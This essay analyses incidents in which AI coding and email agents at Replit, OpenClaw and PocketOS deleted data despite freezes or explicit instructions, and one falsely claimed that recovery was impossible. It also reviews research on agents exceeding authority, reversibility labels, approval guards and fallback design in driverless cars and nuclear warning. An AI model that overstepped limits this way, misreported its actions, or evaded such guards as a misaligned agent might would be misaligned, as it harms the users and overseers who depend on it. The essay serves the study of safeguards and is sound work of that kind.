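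In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code from plain-English requests. He had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything without his permission. SaaStr says he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent kept changing code and then deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,100 companies.

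The app had a single database for both testing and real use, and the agent could write to it in ordinary sessions without having to find a password. Lemkin had assumed that testing and real use had separate databases. According to SaaStr, the agent ran the destructive commands after its queries came back empty. It may have treated the database as empty, but that is a guess. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's own explanation, that it had "panicked instead of thinking", but a model's later account of its motives is weak evidence of what caused the action.

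The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes his 19 July post reporting that the rollback had worked after all. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual. Lemkin had noticed the loss quickly, but that would not have helped if he had believed the agent. He went back to work, and on 20 July the agent broke another freeze in their first exchange of the day.

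### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort her email. It had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then gave it access to her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

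Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshots. The agent ran commands to move everything older than 15 February to the trash, except messages on a list to keep. Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, and at 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop. It carried on, and she had to run to the computer hosting it.

A language model can take in only so much text at once, so a long-running agent periodically replaces its history with a summary, which is called compaction. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she believes the summary dropped her instruction. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) quotes the agent telling her afterwards that it did remember the instruction and had violated it. This is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question had just restated the rule. Her instruction was only text for the model to follow,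 so the agent was able to delete mail with or without it.

Gmail keeps deleted messages in the trash for 30 days, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*, so Yue should have had that long to restore hers. The posts that Willison quotes don't mention whether she did.

### PocketOS's database and backups

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent, the Cursor editor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate set-up for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a storage disk that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway.

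To do this, the agent needed an API token, a password that programs use, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it worked for everything in his Railway account. A single command deleted the production database in nine seconds.

When asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. It also listed the rules it said it had broken. One was never to guess, and another banned destructive or irreversible commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, the git rule didn't cover deleting a Railway volume, and rules that rely on examples often have gaps like this.

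Deleting the volume also deleted its backups. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while renters arrived to collect cars. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

Crane and Railway both confirm that the deleted data was recovered, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway says in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that it keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. But the data came back too late for Saturday's customers, so the deletion was not reversible in time.

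The two accounts differ on whether Railway let users restrict tokens. Crane writes that it did not. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens for a single workspace or project, though he concedes that the set-up process made the broadest token the easiest to create. As he describes them, the narrower tokens limit which projects a program can reach but not which operations it can run there, so Crane's complaint is partly valid.

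### Misjudging the stakes

The PocketOS agent's guess would have failed the threshold inequality even if it had been fairly good. At the shared drive's threshold of 0.001, an agent that was 98% sure a volume belonged only to staging would still be running 20 times the tolerable risk. Checking would have taken almost no effort. But an agent that is certain it is working in staging will put L close to zero, so the inequality will permit the deletion.

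Anthropic found a similar failure in its own cybersecurity tests, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their environment was real. Telling an agent to take care with real systems therefore offers little protection if the agent itself judges whether a system is real.

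In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents exceed their authority. They collected 44 documented cases and expanded them into 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent. Each task has an instruction, completion criteria and a list of actions the user has not authorised. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but not post from the user's account.

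The test environment doesn't block the unauthorised actions, but there is always an authorised way to finish the task. A simulated user answers questions but never volunteers information. Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs.

Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs. The best combination did so in 10.5% and the worst in 26.6%. The tasks come from situations that had already led agents astray, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower. The comparisons within the study are more useful:

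| Condition | Runs that exceeded authority |
|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
| High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| Unauthorised action does direct harm | 17.9% |
| Unauthorised action does no direct harm | 20.8% |
| Malicious instructions planted in the task | 17.6% |
| Ordinary pressures only | 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user first | 14.0% |
| Agent did not | 21.6% |

Higher stakes barely restrained Zhang and colleagues' agents, whereas irreversibility made a large difference in Pochampally's tests. The results may differ because harm and irreversibility are different things, and also because Zhang and colleagues' agents were all working on a task, which made Pochampally's models less likely to consult the user. More capable agents were no better at staying within bounds. According to SmarterArticles, finishing tasks and exceeding authority were not correlated across the 24 combinations.

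The last two rows imply that agents consulted the user in about a third of runs. Consulting may not have caused the lower rate, because agents might be more likely to ask when the limits of their task are already clear. Even when agents asked, they went out of bounds in about one in seven runs.

### Limits outside the agent

Crane concludes that a rule in an agent's instructions is only advice, and that the services the agent connects to have to enforce the limits. He wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't supply, but an agent could supply some of the ones he suggests. It can type the name of a volume as easily as a person can, and if it has access to its user's email, it could answer a confirmation sent there. His suggestion of a prompt on a phone that the agent can't reach is much stronger.

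Restricting the credential is simpler because nobody has to judge each action as it happens. The PocketOS agent's command would have failed if its token had worked only for web addresses. Read-only access would have let Yue's agent make its suggestions without being able to delete anything. In response to Lemkin's loss, Replit's chief executive announced separate development and production databases and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Replit now connects the agent's sessions to the development database. These restrictions reduce L when the agent's judgement is wrong, though they don't improve the judgement itself.

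A delay before deletion helps when the agent needs the power to delete. Railway already kept volumes deleted through its website recoverable for 48 hours, but deletions through the API, which programs use, took effect immediately. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, about a volume that another customer lost on 13 April, a Railway employee explains that the recovery window applies only to the website. On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that it had extended the delay to the API.

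Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have given him more than enough time. The delay offers less protection when nobody notices the loss right away. If an agent deletes a volume at six on Friday evening, the window closes at six on Sunday, before anyone is back at work.

Backups have limits. Replit's *Data recovery* offers Core plan customers seven days of history for a production database, so that history can't be used to undo a mistake discovered more than a week later. A Replit rollback also discards everything done since the checkpoint, including the user's own edits, according to documentation quoted by The Stack.

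An agent can sometimes undo only part of its work. *Revisable by Design* tests a method for users who change their minds halfway through a task. The system finds the earliest step that conflicts with the new instruction, undoes or compensates for everything from there on, and keeps the work before it. In 1,008 runs, this matched the quality of starting from scratch while wasting 14.6 times fewer completed steps. The tools in those runs were simulated, and each came with a label for how reversible it was, which most real tools lack.

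### Grading tools by how hard they are to undo

Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes for such labels and have drafted them for 536 tools that agents use.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Share of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Act | 62.1% |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify | 5.8% |
| R2 | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | 3.4% |
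| R3 | A person or outside process has to help | Ask every time | 7.3% |
| R4 | Nothing can recall or make up for it | Never act alone | 21.5% |

More than half of the tools that change anything are in R4. The draft labels may also be too lenient, since the reviewer rated 67 of 148 tools as harder to undo than the draft did and only six as easier.

A tool's class can depend on how somebody uses it. At the time of the PocketOS incident, customers could undo a volume deletion made on Railway's website, but only Railway could recover a volume deleted through the API, so deletion through the API was R3 at best. Waghmare and Sufi found similar differences with smaller actions. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari.

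Some undo commands caused new damage. In git, the usual command for undoing the last saved change removed a colleague's later change from the project's history and left the agent's in place. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also erased a row that someone else had since added. The database then looked the same as it had before the agent started, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have shown a perfect recovery. A check for later changes prevented both losses by blocking the automatic undo.

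POLAR, the program that blocks a customer-service agent's action unless it can find a way to undo it, has a different weakness because it never carries out its recovery plans to see if they work. Kang and colleagues describe each plan as a hypothesis. The plans' scores also depend on weights that people set by hand. An exact reversal scores 1, while a plan that leaves a loss, such as a cancellation fee, scores 0.855 or 0.81 depending on the kind of loss. All of these scores pass the threshold of 0.80. Raising the threshold to 0.90 would have rejected about a third of 979 plans that the program approved.

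It isn't clear that the plans helped. Kang and colleagues tried a version on airline tasks that recognised only perfect reversals. The airline tools have none, so this version blocked almost every change. It improved the agent's score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full program, a difference well within the margin of error. The benefit may have come simply from stopping a weak agent from acting. Across all the tests POLAR blocked 1,745 actions, but nobody labelled which of them would have been harmful, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. It blocked one model 150 times from processing returns of delivered goods, which customers often request.

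### Messages and secrets

A backup doesn't help if an agent emails a customer list to the wrong company. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put intended messages to outsiders in R4 and don't let a company override that classification.

A backup helps by making u small in the formula for expected loss, qu + (1 − q)L. For a leaked customer list, u is about as large as L, so the expected loss is about L whatever q is. A leaked token is a partial exception because its owner can cancel it within minutes to prevent further use, but the owner can't retrieve anything that somebody has already copied.

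*Revisable by Design* is less strict and treats email as compensable, because the sender can follow up with a correction. That is reasonable for an email with the wrong meeting time, but not for one that contains a confidential contract. A label based only on the tool would be the same for both emails, so R4 is the safer default.

Outgoing messages need protection before they are sent. A mail system that holds them for ten minutes gives the sender a shorter version of Railway's 48-hour window. Waghmare and Sufi's design goes further. Once an agent has read any data, the guard reclassifies as R4 every later action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. This includes fetching a web page, since a web address can contain a secret.

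### How many approvals can one person give?

Waghmare and Sufi applied this guard and two simpler rules to 2,158 recorded agent runs. In some runs, an attacker had planted instructions for the agent to find, and the researchers could match 29 successful attacks each to a specific action. The table shows how many of those actions each rule would have paused, and how often it would have interrupted the 1,209 ordinary runs.

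| When the agent must ask | Approvals requested in ordinary runs | Attack actions paused |
|---|---|---|
| Before severe actions | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Before any change | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| Before any change, with the guard | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |

The guard caught 11 more attacks with only nine more prompts, but all 11 catches depend on treating web pages as a possible leak, and every recording came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Prompting only for severe actions cut the number of prompts by 43% but missed two thirds of the attacks.

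Even so, the guard pauses for approval about 1.6 times per run. Of the 770 ordinary runs that succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an interruption. Suppose an employee starts 40 such runs a day, and one run in 10,000 includes something harmful. The employee would approve nearly 16,000 harmless requests for each harmful one, over about a year of working days. By then the employee would probably be approving requests without reading them carefully, a habit OpenAI warns about.

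The replay counts prompts that nobody had to answer, so it can't measure how often a tired person approves the wrong thing. The review of the draft labels gives a small hint. The reviewer, a co-author of the paper who had no agent waiting for an answer, approved AI-proposed ratings for 139 tools in batches. Waghmare and Sufi later found errors among the proposals, including one that put a browser tool in R0 although it has an option for naming an output file.

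In the replay, using automatic backups to move actions into R1 eliminated only one of 1,904 prompts, because almost no actions in the ordinary runs met the conditions. POLAR has a mode that asks the customer instead of refusing, but it looks for a word of consent in recent messages, so it might count a "yes" to another question as consent.

Grouping decisions is more promising. Yue had asked for one list of suggestions that she could approve or correct before anything happened, a much better use of her attention than a separate prompt for each of several hundred emails. Railway's website also collects proposed changes to a project so that the user can review them together before they take effect. Grouping only helps if the agent can't act before the review, and Yue's agent was able to.

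### Why refusal training is the wrong tool for limiting authority

Developers already have written rules that cover these situations, such as OpenAI's preference for reversible steps and Anthropic's preference for the most cautious option. A model that always followed either company's rules would probably not have deleted Crane's volume.

Fokou (2026) argues in *PARALLAX* that training of this kind improves a model's judgement but doesn't limit what it can do. Fokou compares it to asking employees to follow a security policy that the computer system doesn't enforce. This prevents some accidents but fails against an attacker or a systematic fault.

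Refusal training is particularly ill-suited to preventing unauthorised actions because it teaches a model to recognise harmful requests, such as a request for help with a weapon. Whether an action is authorised depends on what the user has allowed, so the same command to delete a volume is routine if the owner asked for it and a disaster if not. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents overstepped at least as often when the action did no direct harm, and training a model to recognise harm does not teach it to refuse those actions. Training it to refuse more would also make agents turn down deletions that their owners want.

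Permissions aren't a sufficient safeguard either. An agent that tidies a shared drive needs permission to delete files, and no access token can distinguish old drafts from the only signed copy of a contract. Fokou makes the related point that fixed restrictions can't adapt to context. The agent's judgement still matters within the limits of its credentials, and training it to ask when in doubt seems more useful than training it to refuse.

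The outer limit matters more when a system is misaligned. During a routine task, the PocketOS agent searched for a token, found one and used it. A system with a goal of its own would have more reason to search. Restricting the token that a company gives its agent therefore achieves little if the agent can read a file containing a more powerful one.

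## Driverless cars that hesitated, stopped or waited for help

An agent that can't get permission to delete a storage volume normally leaves everything as it was. A driverless car has no equally harmless default, because it keeps moving while its software waits and may block others once it stops. Between 2018 and 2025, cautious rules in American driverless cars played a part in a death, a severe injury and a city-wide traffic jam. None of these cars had a wrong goal, so the incidents show how the rules themselves work, not whether a misaligned system could get round them.

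### A one-second delay in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The table uses the car's data, as reported in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

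| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software detected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | No response |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | An unknown, stationary object | No response |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | About 44.8 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object | No response |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | A bicycle, not in the car's path | No response |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | An unknown object partly in the car's lane | Software planned to steer round it |
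| 1.2 | 43.2 | A bicycle directly ahead | Software began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | A bicycle directly ahead | Software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator turned the wheel |

The software detected the woman in plenty of time but never recognized that she was crossing. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it had to start predicting her path from scratch.

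Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second. During that second it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

Braking for a false alarm can cause a rear-end collision. Other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, though that count doesn't show how often sudden braking was to blame. But if failing to make a necessary emergency stop does 1,000 times as much harm as making an unnecessary one, the car should brake whenever the alarm has more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real. As with the dam, waiting for more information helps only if the information arrives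 in time, and a one-second check was far too long with 1.2 seconds left.

Removing the delay would not have been enough. If the software couldn't avoid a collision within its braking limits, it only slowed the car gradually, because Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. By a rough calculation that ignores the brakes' response time, steady braking at 7 m/s² from that point would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. With the limit on how quickly braking could increase, the impact speed would have stayed above 30 mph.

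Uber relied on the operator to deal with emergencies, but the software gave her no alert when the delay began. She had spent about a third of the drive, including five of the last six seconds, looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also blamed Uber's poor oversight and its failure to guard against complacency, which is common in people who supervise automation that usually works. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. In the inequality, q, the chance that somebody would notice and step in, was much lower than Uber had assumed in its design.

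Uber later removed the delay, allowed hard braking to soften an impact, and put a second person back in the car. It reported no increase in false alarms, which suggests the delay had achieved little, although the cars drove no faster than 25 mph in the new tests, compared with up to 45 mph before.

### Pulling over with a pedestrian underneath

Engineers use the term "minimal-risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that a driverless car should reach when it can't safely continue its trip. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that, despite its name, this condition does not guarantee that the risk is as low as possible. His example is a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 involving a car from Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned mostly by General Motors.

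A human driver in the next lane hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the empty Cruise car. The car braked, hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her, stopping about 1.8 seconds after the impact. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise (2024) published an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent that traces the second movement to two mistakes. Just before the impact, the sensors that help locate a collision had only the woman's raised leg in view, which was sticking out to one side. The software therefore recorded a side impact, which called for a move to the outermost lane, instead of a frontal impact, which would have called for an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane.

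According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the manoeuvre after a collision was meant to minimise risk and disruption. Pulling over makes sense after a scrape, because another driver might hit a car stopped in traffic. Here the car had already stopped, which was safer, but its default action was to move again. If dragging somebody is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should move only when the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 1,000. A best guess about where the impact occurred isn't certain enough to meet that threshold.

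The car also had evidence that something was wrong. One of its cameras had the woman's legs in view throughout, and a front wheel spun as her body resisted the car's movement. The software eventually stopped the car because it treated the resulting mismatch in wheel speeds as a fault. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet.

Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that after any collision a car wait briefly for remote help and stay still until its software has established where every nearby pedestrian is, including anyone under the car. Cruise had been criticized when its cars blocked streets, and Koopman guesses that this encouraged the company to get cars moving quickly. A rule that reduces a visible problem can easily increase a rarer and much more serious one. Cruise recalled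 the software on all 950 of its driverless systems and said that the updated version would have kept the car still.

### When every car asks for help at once

Waiting for remote staff works only if someone is free to answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation before crossing. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests piled up and the slow replies added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars stopping mid-ride and videos of several stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

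A backlog of requests for help can build quickly. In a hypothetical fleet, human helpers can clear 100 requests a minute and normally get 20. If a blackout raises demand to 300 a minute, the backlog initially grows by 200 a minute.

A waiting car sends no new requests, so the backlog stops growing once enough of the fleet has stopped. In a fleet of 3,000 cars, it levels off with 2,000 waiting. The other 1,000 then send 100 requests a minute, which is as many as the helpers can clear, and each stopped car waits 20 minutes for an answer. Doubling the number of helpers would still leave 1,000 cars waiting.

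The normal staffing would be more than enough if the cars requested help independently of one another. The number of requests per minute would then vary around 20 with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and would almost never exceed 100. But the power cut gave all the cars the same reason to request help at the same moment. This is a common-cause failure like those in Knight and Leveson's programs, except that the cars shared a difficulty and did not necessarily make a mistake.

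Other drivers can steer round one stopped taxi, but hundreds can block ambulances and each other. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so helpers may have needed to free particular cars first. He speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays much worse than a staff shortage alone would. Unlike the employee who stops reading approval requests properly, these helpers could have judged every case well and still failed because their answers came too late.

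During the power cut, Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. It said the confirmation checks dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. It has since begun giving the whole fleet information about regional power cuts, so that cars can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. It has also promised to revise its emergency plans.

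Telling the cars about the power cut is a better remedy than hiring more helpers, because it removes much of the doubt that led them to request help. In the invented example, cutting each car's requests by two thirds would eliminate the backlog. But the cars would then depend on the same information, so a false outage report could make the whole fleet less cautious.

### Choosing the fallback beforehand

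Smith cites a US government advisory committee that in late 2024 recommended "break-the-glass plans", which planners prepare in advance for use only in emergencies. For example, a taxi company could decide that during a confirmed power cut, a car that has waited 15 seconds for an answer to its request may cross slowly, as at a four-way stop, or park if it can't cross safely. Under this rule, with 300 requests a minute, no more than 75 cars would be waiting at once. The company would have to accept a higher risk at each junction, but it could test and debate that risk before a power cut happened.

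A misaligned system could overstate an emergency, so someone other than the car should decide when an emergency plan takes effect. In a power cut, that could be the electricity company or a dispatcher.

The fallback can also vary with what the car is still able to do. Cruise had five levels of fault. At the mildest, the car finished its shift, and at the next it completed its trip and returned for repair. With a more serious fault, it pulled over. If it had lost part of its main driving system, it slowed gradually while avoiding places such as junctions, and if it had lost the whole system, it stopped quickly in its lane. Cruise therefore didn't have to choose either fail-safe or fail-operational design for every fault, and the worse the fault, the less the response required of the car. Cruise also varied its response to collisions, but that didn't help when the software was wrong about what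 the car had hit.

A car that stops in its lane to wait for help may not have reached an acceptable fallback. Smith has argued for four years that SAE, the engineering body whose scale defines levels of driving automation, should set a minimum standard for this fallback, known as the minimal-risk condition. He says a car that pauses in live traffic where a human driver wouldn't should arguably count as level 3, which relies on a person to take over, rather than level 4.

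### A second system on the brakes

Volvo had fitted the car in Tempe with automatic emergency braking, a simpler backup that detects an imminent collision and brakes if the driver doesn't. Uber switched this off whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk across the road. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, but the NTSB agreed that switching the system off had removed a layer of protection. The conflict that led Uber to switch it off had been fixable. By December 2018 Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command took priority.

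A backup like this can be simple because it has only one job. Volvo's system had to recognise a collision course and brake, but it didn't have to plan a route or predict traffic several seconds ahead. It would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, slightly before Uber's software detected an emergency.

### Replacing refusal with recovery

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that run on language models. Most guardrails for these agents can only block an action, but the paper's guardrail, ReGuard, also has a backup policy that supplies a safer action.

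The designer first chooses a margin that measures how far the world is from failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. The safety value of a situation is

**V = max over policies (min over time of the margin).**

Each policy, or way of acting, has a lowest future margin, and V is the highest of these. If V is negative, the agent cannot prevent failure whatever it does. ReGuard estimates the corresponding value for each action the agent proposes and replaces the action if that value is zero or less.

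Suppose a car would clear an obstacle by three metres if it swerved now and by one metre if it swerved in one second, but would hit it if it waited two seconds. The guardrail lets the agent drive straight for one more second and then takes over, so it interferes as little as possible while the car can still avoid the obstacle.

Pandya and colleagues trained ReGuard, a small language model, by trial and error in simulators. In the driving test, it steered a car between obstacles using only written descriptions of the scene. The table compares it with a controller that knew the car's exact position and two larger language models without special training.

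| System steering the car | Reached the goal safely | Hit something or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Controller with exact information | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Newer models, or GPT-5 with more time to reason, might narrow the gap. The more useful comparison is between ReGuard and a guardrail that could only stop the agent. Pandya and colleagues used each to protect three driving agents. The stopping guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it blocked an action, whereas a real car would have kept rolling. Agents protected by the stopping guardrail reached the goal no more often than unprotected ones, while those protected by ReGuard reached it most often in all three cases.

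Adding a recovery policy to the stopping guardrail barely helped. The guardrail's monitor had learned to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash, so it often triggered when recovery was no longer possible. Uber's software in Tempe also responded too late to recover. A monitor has to trigger early enough to leave its backup the time and space it needs.

In the shopping test, an agent had to get a basket under $50 before checkout and could remove at most five items. One basket held seven items worth $469.89. An unprotected Llama model removed several cheap items and ran out of removals at $118.98, while ReGuard got the total down to $40.94. Each of the Llama model's removals looked helpful by itself, which shows why looking ahead matters. ReGuard succeeded with seven of the eight baskets, the same as GPT-4o, and the unprotected Llama models succeeded with four or five. A difference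 of two or three baskets is weak evidence that ReGuard performs better.

### Trusting the backup

ReGuard's main weakness was that it overestimated its backup's ability to recover. It caught only 56% of the proposed actions from which the backup would fail to recover. Its training also requires a simulator that reliably reports harm, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many kinds of agent don't have one. A car among obstacles is fairly easy to simulate, but all the possible consequences of an email to a customer are not.

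Pulling over was also a backup, and it failed in San Francisco because it relied on the same wrong assessment of the collision as the rest of the car's software. A backup with its own sensors is less likely to fail this way, though it could still miss a pedestrian who is hard for both systems to detect. Engineers can test a simple backup that only brakes far more thoroughly than one that also steers, but braking is not always the right response.

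For the agent moving the order database, the backup plan might be to switch orders back to the old server. If nobody has tested that switch since the move began, it could lose a day's orders. A misaligned agent could also trigger the backup plan deliberately. For example, if every alarm restores last night's copy of the database, the agent could erase today's records by causing an alarm. The company should therefore save the current records before restoring the old ones, so that it can undo the recovery too.

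## Nuclear attack warning: requiring agreement when there are minutes to decide

Uber's software in Tempe spent its last second checking whether a hazard was real. Officers who receive a warning of nuclear attack have minutes to make the same check, and a mistake either way would do far more harm. If the attack is real, a country that waits may lose the missiles and command posts it needs to respond, but launching on a false alarm starts a nuclear war, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight.

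The United States therefore looks for two kinds of evidence before it treats an attack as real. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report for the US Senate, describes how satellites first detect the heat of a burning rocket motor and ground radars then track the missile. Military planners call this dual phenomenology, because the two sensors respond to different physical effects. Sunlight on clouds can look like a rocket motor to a satellite, but there is no missile for a radar to track. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports that a radar in Greenland once mistook echoes from the moon for missiles. The moon doesn't give off the heat of a rocket launch for a satellite to detect.

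The table shows roughly how much time remains at each stage if the missile comes from a silo on another continent.

| Event | Time left before impact |
|---|---|
| Launch | About 30 minutes |
| Satellites detect the rocket's heat | 25 to 30 minutes |
| Northern radars detect the missile | About 15 minutes |

Officers then have to assess the data, reach the president and pass on any order. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, understood that this left the president three to seven minutes to decide. A launch from a submarine near the coast would leave even less time. One early radar system gave only three to seven minutes' warning of such a launch in total.

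Warnings go through up to three levels of conference call, each with more senior people than the last. From January 1979 to June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine calls at the first level and another 147 about detections that might threaten North America. They moved to the second level four times. By the time Hart and Goldwater wrote, they had never held a third-level call, which includes the president.

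How much evidence a warning requires depends on what people will do with it. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction from the command responsible for US nuclear forces. The instruction requires warning of an attack on North America to be unambiguous, but it accepts more false reports of short-range missiles fired at troops abroad to get warnings out faster. Those troops mainly use the warning to protect themselves, and taking cover unnecessarily does little harm.

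### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, falsely showed a mass Soviet missile launch. Engineers had been testing software with a simulated attack. According to the U.S. Space Force, they meant to run the test on an offline backup system, but the simulated data got into the live system and spread to other command posts.

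*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) explained the incident to President Carter. Brown, the defense secretary, wrote that NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, while the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Other command posts received some sensor data directly, and officers there noticed the mismatch within a minute. In under six minutes, the officers on the conference call concluded that the attack wasn't real. By then, fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

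Brown assured Carter that no US nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports instead that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown wrote within days of the incident but had a reason to reassure the president. According to Foreign Relations of the United States' *National Security Policy*, Carter wrote on Brown's memo that this was "a serious mistake" and that someone should have told him immediately.

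The two-sensor rule deserves most of the credit here. The simulation looked like a real attack by design, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell from their display that it was false. Officers had the second source they needed, one that the faulty data had not reached.

Brzezinski also held back during one of these alarms. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, recounts in a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive that an aide woke Brzezinski to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski decided to wait for confirmation before calling Carter. The aide rang again to report 2,200 missiles. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, the aide rang once more to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. Gates heard this story from Brzezinski. Its date is uncertain: the National Security Archive places it in November 1979 and Kimball (2019) in June 1980.

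The June 1980 alarms had a different cause. To check that its lines to the other command posts worked, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. On 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles and then 200. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, it took less than two minutes for bomber crews to receive orders to start their engines, and after twelve minutes the Pentagon's display also began to show missiles, including 220 that had supposedly already landed. NORAD's own display, which received its data by another route, showed none.

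Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why officers soon decided that the data were false. No sensor had detected a launch, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts had different numbers. Only the first depends on the two-sensor rule, while the other two depended on officers knowing what an attack should look like and on the fault happening to produce random numbers. If the chip had caused a common-cause failure by sending the same plausible attack data to every command post, the officers would have had only the sensors to show that the data were false.

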